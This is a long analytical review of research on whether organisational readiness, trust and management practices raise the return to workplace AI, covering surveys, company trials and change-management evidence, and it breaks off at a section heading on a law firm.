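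Google also sells AI tools and the data systems that help companies use them. Its Google Cloud page summarising the seven capabilities, *Introducing the DORA AI Capabilities Model* (Storer and DeBellis, 2025), includes an invitation to try one of its AI products. This commercial interest does not make the results wrong, and DORA does publish unwelcome ones. In 2024 it reported that AI adoption was associated with slower and less stable software delivery. In 2025 it tested whether AI made instability less harmful and found no evidence that it did.

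The seven interactions may not be stable, since the relationship between AI and speed of delivery changed from negative to positive between 2024 and 2025. A second survey could show which interactions recur. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) combines the 2025 study with a financial framework, according to the RDEL newsletter article *How can engineering leaders calculate the return on their AI investments*, so it does not retest the interactions.

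### Encouragement in America and Europe

*Mind the Gap*, by Bick and colleagues, covers all kinds of workers in the United States and six European countries. They surveyed about 5,000 people per country in mid-2025 and about 3,000 in early 2026. In 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of the European workers. The European figures ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain.

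The 2026 survey included a three-question index of management practices. Workers who scored their employer one standard deviation higher were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. This link disappeared once Bick and colleagues accounted for whether the employer encouraged AI use, provided tools and offered training. Good management may therefore increase AI use through encouragement and tools.

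| Support from the employer | Share of workers using AI |
|---|---|
| No encouragement, tools or training | 10% |
| Tools only | 21% |
| Encouragement only | 47% |

Training did not predict use once the researchers accounted for the other two. It may still help people use AI well, but this comparison does not measure that.

Bick and colleagues then calculated how much of the gap in AI use between America and Europe these factors could account for. They multiplied the difference in each factor between the two regions by the strength of its link with AI use. For example, if encouraged workers are 37 percentage points more likely to use AI, as in the table, and encouragement is 23 points more common in America, then encouragement would account for 0.37 × 23, or about 8.5 points of the gap.

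The actual gap averaged 10.9 points. Differences in age, education, sex, occupation, industry and company size accounted for 55% of it when encouragement was left out of the calculation. When encouragement was included, it alone accounted for 80% of the gap. The two percentages overlap because the industries and occupations where AI is common are also those where employers encourage it. A slide in *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (Sadun, 2026) gives the 80% as a share of what remains after the other differences, but Bick and colleagues report it as a share of the whole gap.

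Bick and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, and there are good reasons to doubt that encouragement causes most of the gap. Adding encouragement to the other characteristics raised the share of the variation in AI use that they could explain from 16–19% to 42–47%, depending on the country, which is a very large jump for one survey question. People who use AI may be more likely to notice or remember their employer's encouragement, and employers probably encourage AI most where staff have already found it useful.

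Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, describes how this could happen. A worker finds and tries a tool, and colleagues copy the idea before a manager notices and decides whether to support or restrict it. Demirer also points out that 61% of Americans use generative AI outside work, compared with 43% to 55% of people in the European countries. An employer's encouragement can hardly explain most private use, so some of the difference at work may come from habits that people bring with them.

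Sadun asks whether European employers encourage AI use less than American employers because of organisational problems, such as poor information and resistance to change, or because they are adapting sensibly to different labour laws, regulations and skills. If they are adapting sensibly, urging them to copy American employers could raise use without much benefit.

### Time saved and pay

Bick and colleagues also asked AI users how many more hours they would have needed the previous week to do the same work without AI. On average, users spent 3.19 hours with AI and saved 1.92 hours, or 0.6 hours for each hour of use. Users saved 6.1% of their working time in the United States and 4.8% in the country with the lowest figure.

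The difference is much larger when non-users count as saving nothing. American workers as a whole saved about 2.3% of their time, compared with an average of 1.4% in the six European countries and 1.0% in France. The American figure combines the 37.1% of workers who had used AI in the previous week with the 6.1% of their time that those users saved. If they had saved 4.8%, the national figure would still have been 1.8%, the same as in Britain, the highest European figure.

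The countries therefore differ mainly in how many people use AI, not in how much each user gains. This fits the version of the four-cell example in which ready companies use a tool more but gain no more from each hour of use. However, *Mind the Gap* compares savings between countries and industries, not between encouraged and unencouraged users, so it doesn't test this directly.

The survey may also understate differences between users. Bick and colleagues counted any answer above four hours as five, so someone who saved ten hours is recorded the same as someone who saved five. If good organisation mainly helps a few people save a lot of time, this measure would miss much of its effect.

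Estimates of time saved can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction than before AI. The tools did not get worse over that year, so the drop may reflect different respondents, higher expectations or more time spent correcting AI's work, which engineering leaders reported doing more than developers did.

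Time savings do not necessarily raise pay. Bick and colleagues cite Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who used Danish data up to 2024 and found that AI adoption had no meaningful effect on employment or earnings in a small number of occupations particularly exposed to generative AI. This is an important reason to be cautious about optimistic survey answers, but companies may still have benefited.

Pay is a poor measure of whether encouragement raises a company's return. Suppose encouragement raises use by 37 percentage points and each user saves 5.8% of their time, the average across the seven countries. The workforce as a whole would then save about 2.1% of its hours. If all of that became extra output and workers received a tenth of its value, pay would rise by only 0.2%. The company would keep the rest, or lose it if people used the time for something else. Output per worker would be a better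 measure, but researchers would have to link it to what each employer encouraged.

### Trust in management

DORA's seven capabilities do not include trust in management, and *Mind the Gap* measures encouragement instead. An employer may strongly encourage AI use among workers who do not trust it. Use could then rise while workers keep quiet about the time they save.

In one of DORA's interviews, a developer said that AI had made it possible to release features faster, and that managers had responded with shorter deadlines. DORA found no link between AI adoption and burnout, and suggests that higher expectations may cancel out the relief from AI. If workers learn that every hour they save leads to a tighter deadline, they have less reason to look for further savings. A company that raises its targets could then gain in the first year and lose later, so a single survey might make low trust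 appear to produce good results.

Trust could also raise the return to technology by leading companies to delegate more. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that companies from high-trust regions delegated more decisions. Decentralised American companies gained about 6 percentage points more from having more IT. Delegation may matter more for generative AI, which Sadun argues makes experiments by staff more valuable.

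However, the effect through this route may be small. If higher trust led 10 more companies in every 100 to decentralise, the average gain would rise by only 0.6 points, based on the 6-point difference found for IT. The closest direct test of trust in management, the study of how employers handle mistakes, did not measure performance.

### When trust in AI is too high or too low

Surveys do measure trust in AI tools, but the results are hard to interpret. In DORA's survey, 24% of respondents trusted the quality of AI output a lot or a great deal, 46% trusted it somewhat and 30% trusted it little or not at all. Yet more than 80% thought AI had made them more productive. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in ten thought AI had made them more productive even though they trusted its output little or not at all.

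DORA cannot test whether trust changes the benefits of AI use, because its adoption score includes trust. If two developers use AI equally often, the one who trusts it more gets a higher score. DORA combined the answers about use and trust because they rise and fall together, and because each leads to the other. The combined score is a reasonable measure of general attitude to AI, but it doesn't separate how much developers use AI from how much they trust its output.

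Some distrust of AI is distrust of the people who introduce it. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that developers worry not only about wrong code but also about losing skills, losing jobs and malicious use. Researchers who ask only "how much do you trust AI?" may therefore also be measuring trust in management.

Demirer argues that attitudes are unlikely to explain why Americans use AI more than Europeans. Demirer cites a 2023 survey in which at most about 35% of people in the United States and in each of the five European countries shown were willing to trust AI systems. This evidence is about adoption and does not show whether workers with more trust get better results from the same tool.

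They may get worse ones. Suppose a tool produces 100 drafts. Each correct draft saves 15 minutes, and each wrong draft that a worker accepts takes 90 minutes to fix later. Checking a draft takes four minutes and reveals any error. The table shows the total minutes saved.

| What the worker does | 80 of 100 drafts correct | 97 of 100 drafts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every draft | 0 | 0 |
| Checks every draft | 800 | 1,055 |
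| Accepts every draft | −600 | 1,185 |

With the weaker tool, the most trusting worker does worst and the one who checks does best. With the better tool, checking takes more time than it saves. Skipping the check saves time only when the share of wrong drafts multiplied by 90 minutes is less than four minutes, which means the tool must be more than about 95.6% accurate.

If the gains from AI rise with trust up to a point and then fall, a regression with an ordinary interaction term could show no effect, because a straight line through them might be flat. *How organizational AI adoption and employee AI skills fit* found that trust in AI changed the indirect link between adoption and performance, but a study would need a squared term to show whether the gains peak.

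Trusting AI with tasks beyond its abilities can make work worse. Bick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants access to GPT-4. The consultants did more work, and did it better, on tasks within the model's abilities, but access to AI lowered the quality of their work on tasks designed to be beyond them.

People may also fail to notice when a tool makes them slower. DORA cites a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Self-reported benefits are particularly unreliable for studying trust, because someone who trusts a tool too much will probably also overestimate how much it has helped them.

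Too little trust can also reduce the benefits of AI. In a study at the University of California, Berkeley, which DORA also describes, student developers readily used AI for mechanical tasks but largely ignored it when they had to interpret difficult code. They sometimes rejected accurate suggestions that would have saved them time, because they wanted to stay in control and understand the work.

These experiments used tools from early 2025 or earlier. As models improve, it should become sensible to accept more output without checking, but the harm an error does matters as much as its likelihood. An unsupervised AI agent that changes live software could do far more damage than a bad draft. If each accepted error in the example lost 400 minutes instead of 90, checking every output would save time overall unless the tool was right more than 99% of the time.

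## Experiments inside and across companies

The best test of whether readiness raises the return to AI would randomise both access to the tool and support for managing change. Many experiments randomise only one, which limits what they can show.

### Randomising the tool, the organisation or both

Suppose help with managing change turns an unready company into a ready one. With the figures from the four-cell example, output per worker is then 100 at companies with neither the help nor the AI tool, 102 with only the tool, 110 with only the help and 118 with both. The table shows what researchers would find if they randomised both the help and the tool, or only one of them.

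| What researchers randomise | Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool and the help | (118 − 110) − (102 − 100) | 6 | How much the help adds to the gain from the tool |
| Only the tool | Gain at companies that were already ready, minus gain at unready ones | 6 | How much the gains differ, but not whether readiness is the reason |
| Only the help, at companies that all have the tool | 118 − 102 | 16 | The interaction (6) plus the direct effect of the help (10) |

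The third design exaggerates the interaction because no company in it gets the help without the tool. The exaggeration disappears if the help is useless on its own, as instructions for a particular machine would be. Companies with both would then reach 108, and subtracting the 102 at companies with only the tool would give the correct interaction of 6.

In an experiment with four groups, the interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice that of a comparison between two halves of the same sample. Detecting an interaction as large as the tool's average effect therefore takes four times as many companies as detecting the average effect itself.

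### A four-group trial at one company

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with four such groups at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. It is the source of Sadun's finding that individuals with AI had ideas as good as those of human teams without it. The researchers assigned 791 professionals to work with or without generative AI, alone or in pairs of one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist. Each person or pair spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit, and several evaluators judged the proposals.

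The experiment tests teamwork as the organisational feature, and its design can show whether AI adds more to the work of pairs or of individuals. Individuals with AI matched pairs without it, but this doesn't show whether AI and teamwork are substitutes, because that depends on how much AI improved the pairs' work.

The Procter & Gamble trial cannot show whether company culture affects the gain from AI, because all 791 participants worked for the same company. If its staff have unusually high trust in their managers, that trust may have increased the gain, but the trial includes no low-trust company for comparison. Adding more participants from Procter & Gamble would not solve this. The company also spent a year designing the experiment with the researchers, which a company with poor relations between managers and staff might never agree to do.

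### One tool in 66 companies

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomised only access to an AI tool at 66 large companies. Between September 2023 and October 2024, about half of 7,137 workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft. The team tracked workers' behaviour through the software, so the results do not depend on their memories.

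Workers who received Copilot used it in 41% of weeks on average. Company averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%, although all the companies had volunteered for an early trial. The company people worked for alone explained 25.6% of the variation in their use, compared with the roughly 2% expected by chance with 66 companies and about 3,600 licence holders. Workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 11.8%, and industry explained less than a fifth as much as company did.

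Something about the company clearly affects use, but the trial does not show what. Dillon and colleagues suggest training or management practices as possible explanations, but they could not measure either. Companies also chose which workers to enter in the trial, so some may have picked keener people than others.

Receiving a Copilot licence reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. Among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had received a licence, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. The ratio of the two figures implies that receiving a licence turned about 36% of recipients into regular users. If regular users save the same amount everywhere, each licence saves about 0.4 hours a week at a company where that share is 10%, and about 2.5 hours where it is 70%. Differences in use alone could therefore make a licence save six or seven times as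 much email time at one company as at another. The trial did not measure what people produced with the time they saved.

Time spent in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. This fits Weiner's distinction between changes that one person can make alone and changes that depend on colleagues. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, because each company could buy no more than 300 licences. Dillon and colleagues found few differences in the effects for workers with more such colleagues, and suspect that larger changes need time and effort from the whole organisation.

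Surveying trust or readiness before a trial like this would let researchers test whether the gain from AI varies with either. With only 66 companies, though, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a link only if the trust score explained about a tenth of the variation in measured gain between companies.

### A tool that workers had reason to resist

The clearest causal evidence that an organisational barrier can block a useful technology comes from football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a better die, the metal tool workers press through sheets of artificial leather to cut out panels. Their die cut more pentagons from each sheet and, by a conservative estimate, lowered total costs by about 1% in an industry where profits average 8% of sales.

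In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen companies and showed cutters how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. When the researchers asked 18 companies why they were not using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it.

The cutters had good reason to oppose the new die. More than 90% of the companies paid them per piece, with no reward for saving material, and the die slowed them down at first, so they would earn less while the owner kept the savings. Some cutters therefore misled their employers. One told the owner that the die produced only two to four extra panels per sheet, after privately telling the researchers that it produced 10 to 12.

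In a second experiment, the researchers randomly divided the 31 companies that had received the die and were still in business. At 16 of them, the owners got a reminder about the die and an offer of another demonstration. At the other 15, the researchers also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter ($150) and one printer ($120) a one-time payment of about a month's earnings. To receive the full amount, the workers had to show the owner that they could use the die well.

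Thirteen companies in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five companies in the payment group had adopted it, and none in the comparison group had. After allowing for differences between the types of company, the offer raised the adoption rate by 32 percentage points, with a standard error of 12, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 8 and 56 points. A difference this large would also rarely arise by chance, according to a test designed for small samples. After about a year, the estimate was lower, at 27 points, and less certain (standard error 14), partly because one company in the comparison group had adopted the die.

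The payments totalled $270 per company, less than the roughly $413 a month the median company could save by using the die.

The offer combined money with an explanation to the owner, 20 free sheets for practice and $50 for other costs, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Atkin and colleagues argue that neither the subsidy nor the extra attention can explain the results. Their account of the conflict also fits one of the largest companies in the city, which paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus and bought 40 dies without having received a free one.

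This experiment randomised only the organisational change, but it comes close to measuring an interaction. Without the new die, workers would have had nothing to demonstrate and no payment to earn, so the offer could do little to improve performance except through the die. It changed the return to having the die by getting more companies to use it. The return to using the die depended much less on the organisation, because the same number of pentagons fits on a sheet in every factory.

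The barrier was a pay rule and the distorted information it produced, which are fairly different from culture in the sense of shared values. Trust was also involved, as one cutter expected the owner to keep all the savings and turned down the payment as "not worth all the tensions in future". Piece rates also strongly reward individual performance, which management surveys usually count as good practice. Here, as with the sales engineers' quotas in Sadun's study, that reward made a new tool harder to introduce.

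The analyst who did not report the hours an AI tool saved was protecting free time or a job, while the cutters were protecting their wages. In both cases, the employer depends on accurate information from workers who may lose out by providing it.

### Showing startups how others reorganised

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a much larger trial of organisational help, this time with AI. It covers 515 young, fast-growing companies in an online programme run by the business school INSEAD. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, all of them received about $25,000 in credits for AI services, access to leading models and three hours of technical training a week.

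The groups differed in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, 255 startups studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, and 260 studied general topics such as identifying customers and testing ideas. In one case studied by the first group, a company's staff had collected unpaid invoices through eight steps, moving information between programs. The company automated the process and left staff to handle only the exceptions.

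The researchers had registered their planned outcomes in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025). The table sets the results beside that plan.

| Outcome | Startups shown how others reorganised, compared with the rest | Status in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses found | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) | Primary |
| Has paying customers | 11 percentage points, or 18%, more likely | Part of a primary index |
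| Has launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely | Part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Secondary |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) | Secondary |
| Demand for staff | No change | Secondary |

In a rough calculation from the group sizes, the unadjusted difference in paying customers has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the true gain could be as small as 3 points or as large as 19. Adjusting for which startups already had customers would narrow this range. By the same calculation, the 4.7-point difference in product launches could easily be due to chance.

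Revenue is harder to judge, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. Suppose each group has 250 startups, of which 225 earn $2,000 and 25 earn $40,000. The average is $5,800. If the top 25 in one group earned $92,000 instead, that group's average would rise to $11,000, 1.9 times as high, although nine startups in ten had gained nothing. An average that depends on so few companies could change a lot if the trial were repeated. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 in the ten weeks.

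thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, a set of AI-assisted notes on the paper, mentions a chart in which 46.6% of the startups shown how others reorganised had revenue, against 48.1% of the rest. If those figures are from the end of the programme, the workshops increased how much the successful startups earned but not how many earned anything. That would be hard to reconcile with the gain in paying customers.

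Two other results, the number of AI uses and the amount of capital sought, may partly reflect what the workshops taught founders to say. Startups reported their AI uses every week, and founders who had just heard that AI could change every part of a company may have been quicker to notice and list them. Reviewers removed invalid and repeated entries but could not add uses that other founders had left out. The capital figure is what founders said they wanted to raise, and one of the workshop cases praised a company for putting off raising money.

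Even with these doubts, the trial is good evidence that knowing how to reorganise is valuable to a company that already has AI. It does not measure the interaction between the workshops and AI, because no startup attended the workshops without having AI. Advice on reorganising around AI would probably do little for a startup without it, though some of the advice, such as selling a service by hand before automating it, would make sense for any startup. The other group also had useful lessons, so the results compare two courses rather than a course with no course.

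The trial provides less evidence about culture. The median startup had four people, so founders could change how everyone worked straight after a workshop. They had no middle managers to persuade and few routines to give up. This may be why the gains came within weeks, and it fits the pattern by firm age that McElheran and colleagues found in American manufacturing. An established company might learn just as much from the workshops but fail to act on what it learned.

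Startups with technically trained founders did not gain noticeably more, and startups that were further ahead when the programme began generally did not either. The effect on winning customers was larger among startups that had none, but those that already had customers could not win a first one. These comparisons do not support the idea that better-run companies gain more, but they are only weak evidence against it, because a sample of 515 companies can reliably detect only interactions more than seven times the median size that Aguinis and colleagues found.

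### What managers do with news about AI

Larger companies depend on middle managers to carry out plans. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) tested how information affects managers' willingness to do this. In November 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee. Each watched one of three videos, which were about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it replaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

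The researchers registered four main outcomes in advance: plans to use AI in the manager's own team, willingness to argue for AI within the company, plans for staff numbers, and willingness to argue for hiring rather than layoffs.

The video about job losses lowered both AI outcomes by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. Managers who saw the video also planned for fewer staff, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not holding back AI to protect jobs. Their willingness to argue for hiring did not change.

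The video about productivity had no significant average effect on any outcome, and Merritt and colleagues can rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Over 70% of the managers already viewed AI favourably, so few were left to convince. Among managers whose teams seldom used AI, the video increased willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations.

An executive who promotes AI mainly by praising its productivity may therefore change few minds, while talk of replacing staff could turn the managers who have to introduce it against the plan. But these managers answered a paid online survey just after watching a video from researchers, and they might respond differently to an announcement from their own employer. Even a manager who scores lower on the survey may still introduce the tool when head office asks for it.

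If support from senior executives reassured managers, the video about job losses should have had less effect where that support was strong. Plans to use AI fell by a similar amount in most kinds of company, but staffing plans fell more where executive support was weak. The staffing difference is one of 40 possible interactions in the main comparisons (five characteristics, four outcomes and two videos), so it may be due to chance.

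### Targets, peer support and simulated employees

A company can also change what it rewards. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines a company that set employees a target for using an AI assistant and later lowered it. Use fell, but about 90% of the decline came from repeated queries or queries unrelated to work. Work-related use did not fall to a comparable extent, and sales rose among the employees whose individual output the researchers could observe. The researchers could not see whether employees used the assistant's answers, so it is unclear how lowering the target would have raised sales. The finding about queries is more secure. It suggests that counting queries can overstate adoption where an employer pushes AI hard, because much of the activity may be staff trying to meet a target.

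*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) sets out a trial of support for people learning with generative AI. Some less experienced participants get a suggested order of topics, some get more time and others get guidelines for working with peers. The trial could show which kind of support helps AI users most. But all these groups have AI, so comparing them cannot show whether peer support helps more with AI than without it.

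Trials like these are still rare. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that a company with three plans for introducing AI normally has to pick one and wait months for the results, and never learns how the other two would have worked. Randomising teams or offices solves this, but mainly large, wealthy companies are willing to pay for it. The paper proposes that companies first test every plan on AI agents that imitate their employees. This might help them discard bad plans cheaply, but it would be poor evidence on trust, because the simulated employees' reactions to a distrusted manager depend on the model and its data, and the open question is how real employees react.

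A company that is introducing a tool gradually can run a randomised trial more cheaply. If it has 80 teams and can equip only half of them this year, it can draw lots to decide which teams go first and, separately, which managers get extra help with the change. Halfway through the year it would have four groups of 20 teams. With so few teams, the trial could detect only a large interaction between the tool and the extra help, and the result would apply to one company's culture, but several companies that ran the same trial could pool and compare their results.

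## Leadership commitment and change management: cases, reviews and executive surveys

Most companies introduce AI without running trials, relying on their senior managers' commitment and on change management, which consultants and business schools have taught for decades. There is far more advice about both than evidence that either raises the return to a technology.

### From a case for change to follow-up

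When a company introduces an AI tool, change management usually means explaining why the company needs the tool, having a senior manager openly support it, and letting affected staff help plan its introduction. The company then trains people, changes any targets or bonuses that discourage use, and checks months later whether the new way of working has lasted.

Stouten, Rousseau and De Cremer (2018), in *Successful Organizational Change*, compared seven popular models of organisational change. The oldest, by Kurt Lewin, has three phases: "unfreezing" old habits, making the change and "refreezing" the new ones. John Kotter's has eight steps and begins with creating a sense of urgency. Jeff Hiatt's ADKAR model (awareness, desire, knowledge, ability, reinforcement) focuses on individual employees. The models have much in common but differ on where to begin. In some, the first step is to ask staff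 what is wrong, while Kotter and Hiatt largely accept top managers' view of the problem and start by persuading everyone else. Apart from one critique of Kotter's model, Stouten and colleagues found no direct tests of any of the seven.

Rousseau and ten Have (2022), in *Evidence-based change management*, describe an international company they call Ozwell, which had worn out its staff with a year of failed improvement projects. The board stopped launching new plans. A team of three consulted clients and others about what was going wrong, and managers shortened the list of projects. Ozwell then trained its top 30 managers, who helped train the next 30, and together they set up more than a dozen pilot projects lasting up to six months.

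Managers cannot easily learn these skills from experience. Rousseau and ten Have contrast managers with a surgeon who performs a dozen operations a week and soon sees how the patients are doing. A manager may oversee two or three changes a year, all different, and wait months or years for the results.

### How good is the research?

*Effects of Change Interventions* (2014) reviewed 563 studies of organisational change from the previous 30 years. Most were one-shot studies, which are poor at showing whether the change caused the result, and few repeated earlier work. *Difficult but Doable* (2014), a reply by Barends, Janssen and colleagues to critics of their review, counted only 17 cohort studies, which follow groups over time, and 14 case-control studies, which start from good and bad results and look back for differences. According to The Oxford Review's *The essential guide to evidence-based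 organisational change*, only ten studies were randomised trials with measurements before and after.

The critics objected that such a ranking makes case studies look worthless, and that experiments in companies are hard to run. Barends and colleagues replied that case studies can be valuable for finding out how and why a change works, but that the difficulty of running experiments does not excuse weak evidence on whether it works.

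Rousseau and ten Have are more confident in their more recent guide. They recommend specific goals, a repeated and meaningful vision, fair treatment of people who lose out, temporary arrangements such as pilots, and regular feedback. They also think practices work better in combination, such as training followed by coaching, as the theory of complementarity would suggest.

Ten Have also co-wrote the sceptical 2014 review and works for a change-management consultancy, so the greater confidence of the newer work needs explaining. One reason may be that research outside the study of organisational change supports much of the advice. Stouten and colleagues, for instance, drew on general research about goals, leadership and problem-solving. An experiment can be good evidence that people work harder towards specific goals, but it does not show that a company that sets such goals will get more from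 AI. Rousseau and ten Have report little evidence either way on outside consultants.

### The claim that 70% of changes fail

Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, examined five published versions of the claim that 70% of change programmes fail and found no valid and reliable evidence for them. Presentations on change management often begin with this claim.

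StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, a blog post by a former consultant, traces the origins of the 70% figure. In 1993 Michael Hammer and James Champy gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50% to 70% of companies that re-engineered their processes did not get the dramatic results they wanted. Two years later Hammer wrote that people had distorted the remark and that re-engineering had no inherent failure rate. In 2000 Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria called a 70% failure rate for all change a "brutal fact", without giving a source. A 2008 article by Bain consultants relied on a 2002 article that relied on Beer and Nohria. Kotter's figure, also from 2008, was a personal estimate, and it counted changes that finished late, went over budget or never started.

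Academics repeated the claim too. Burnes and Jackson wrote in *Success and failure in organizational change* (2011) that there was "substantial evidence" for it. Their paper appeared in the same journal as Hughes's, earlier that year. Hughes's *Reflections* (2022) describes how the editors of a 2021 special issue of *Human Relations* cited his 2011 paper when they stated that most changes fail, although it had argued the opposite. The journal refused to publish a correction.

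Most changes may still fail. Hughes doubts that any single failure rate could be meaningful, since it depends on who is asked and when. One of Hughes's examples, mentioned by StrategyU, is a study of restructuring at 11 American hospitals, where employees could believe that costs and quality had got worse when they had improved.

### Why consultancies' success rates cannot settle it

StrategyU also collects success rates from consultancies' and research firms' own surveys.

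| Survey | Success rate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bain, 2024 | 12% | Changes that met their original ambition in full |
| McKinsey, 2021 | About 30% | Changes that improved performance and kept the improvement |
| Gartner, 2024 | 48% | Changes that met their business targets |
| Prosci, 2023 | 88% | Only projects with "excellent" change management |

Much of this range comes from differing definitions. Consultancies put more weight on comparisons within a survey. In McKinsey's survey, companies that took all 24 recommended actions had a success rate of 78%, compared with 31% overall. BCG reports a success rate of about 80% where six favourable conditions were all present, compared with 30% overall.

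Gaps as large as these can appear even if the recommended actions achieve nothing. Suppose that 80% of 100 easy changes and 10% of 200 hard ones succeed, however well managers handle them. Companies find it simpler to take every recommended action when a change is easy, so they do so in 60 of the easy changes and only 10 of the hard ones. The success rate is then 70% (49 of 70) for changes where companies took every action and 22% (51 of 230) for the rest.

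Failure can also prevent change management actions, because a company that abandons a programme halfway will not have taken the later steps. Survey respondents usually know how the project ended, so they may call its change management excellent because the project succeeded. The firms that publish the figures sell change management services, so they have little reason to look for such problems.

### McKinsey's high performers

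For McKinsey's 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues questioned 1,719 people at all levels of organisations in 97 countries in May and June. They found that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, which has been reported as 37% of companies seeing an effect on profit. The share of respondents had hardly changed in a year, although 80% of those who used AI in their own work said it made them more productive.

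About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and also called its value significant. Tinkoff and colleagues label the organisations of these 92 respondents "high performers" and compare them with those of 1,429 others who reported AI use. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. Respondents from high performers were twice as likely to say that senior leaders showed real commitment to AI projects, and twice as likely to report a set process for measuring AI's effects.

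With 92 high performers, the margin of error on their three-quarters figure is about 9 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap in redesign. The design resembles the case-control studies that Barends and colleagues recommend, but they insist on selecting successes by objective, validated criteria. McKinsey relied on the same respondents to describe the practices and judge the profits. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a study of corporate executives, found that perceived productivity gains from AI were larger than measured ones. The researchers think this is probably because revenue takes time to arrive, but it is still a reason to treat executives' estimates with caution.

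Some of the practices could be results of success. McKinsey's description of committed leaders includes continued funding, which is easier to get for a project that already makes money. A company that doesn't measure AI's effects may also gain as much as one that credits AI with 5% of its profit, without knowing it. High performers were also twice as likely to use coding agents at scale, so they may use more AI without gaining more from each use.

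Redesigning workflows did not guarantee high performance. The percentages and respondent numbers imply that about 68 high performers and 357 others had redesigned their workflows, so only about 16% of the companies that did so were high performers, compared with about 2% of those that did not.

### What leaders say and what they do

Employees' feelings about AI were related to their company's productivity, but managers' feelings were not, according to a working paper by Mark Ma, a business researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues, which is summarised in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The team combined millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor with American public companies' accounts and hundreds of announcements about AI investment and layoffs. Their tracker of sentiment about AI also draws on earnings calls and covers more than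 3,200 firms, according to the introduction to a June 2026 interview with Ma in the Miami Herald, *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

This is compatible with McKinsey's result about committed leaders, because Ma's team measured how positive managers sounded, whereas McKinsey asked whether leaders championed and funded AI projects. Executives can praise AI without funding it. IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports a count by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in which the share of sentences about productivity that mentioned AI rose from 1.5% in late 2022 to 15.6% in late 2025. Yet the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average.

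The lack of a link may also arise because nearly all executives are optimistic about AI. Their optimism would then vary too little to explain differences in productivity, even if it matters.

Ma infers from the result for employees that fear of losing their jobs makes them less productive, and that companies which cut jobs in the name of AI therefore undo its benefits. This is plausible and fits the analyst and the football cutters who had reasons to keep quiet about savings. But the causation could run the other way, because companies with weak productivity are more likely to cut jobs, which gives their staff good reason to write bitterly about AI. The result also concerns a direct link with productivity, not moderation.

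Employees' opinions of AI are also hard to separate from their opinions of management. The AI-Driven Enterprise Institute, a benchmarking organisation, analysed more than 500,000 Glassdoor reviews, according to HR Dive. Reviewers who wrote negatively about AI rated senior leaders 2.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.34 among those who wrote positively, a wider gap than for pay or work-life balance. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports an even larger gap in Glassdoor's own analysis, 1.9 against 4.0. Ma's sentiment score may therefore partly measure trust in management. The score probably doesn't just reflect general discontent, because Ma found employees much more negative about AI than about their company as a whole.

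Employees' attitudes toward AI have worsened as it has spread. According to Glassdoor figures in HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*, 81% of comments about AI were positive in 2019 and 43% in 2026. Axios reports that a quarter of the reviews that listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs. Cai's *Mixed Signals* likewise associates generative AI with greater fear for jobs and worse ratings of chief executives.

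### One tool in two divisions of a law firm

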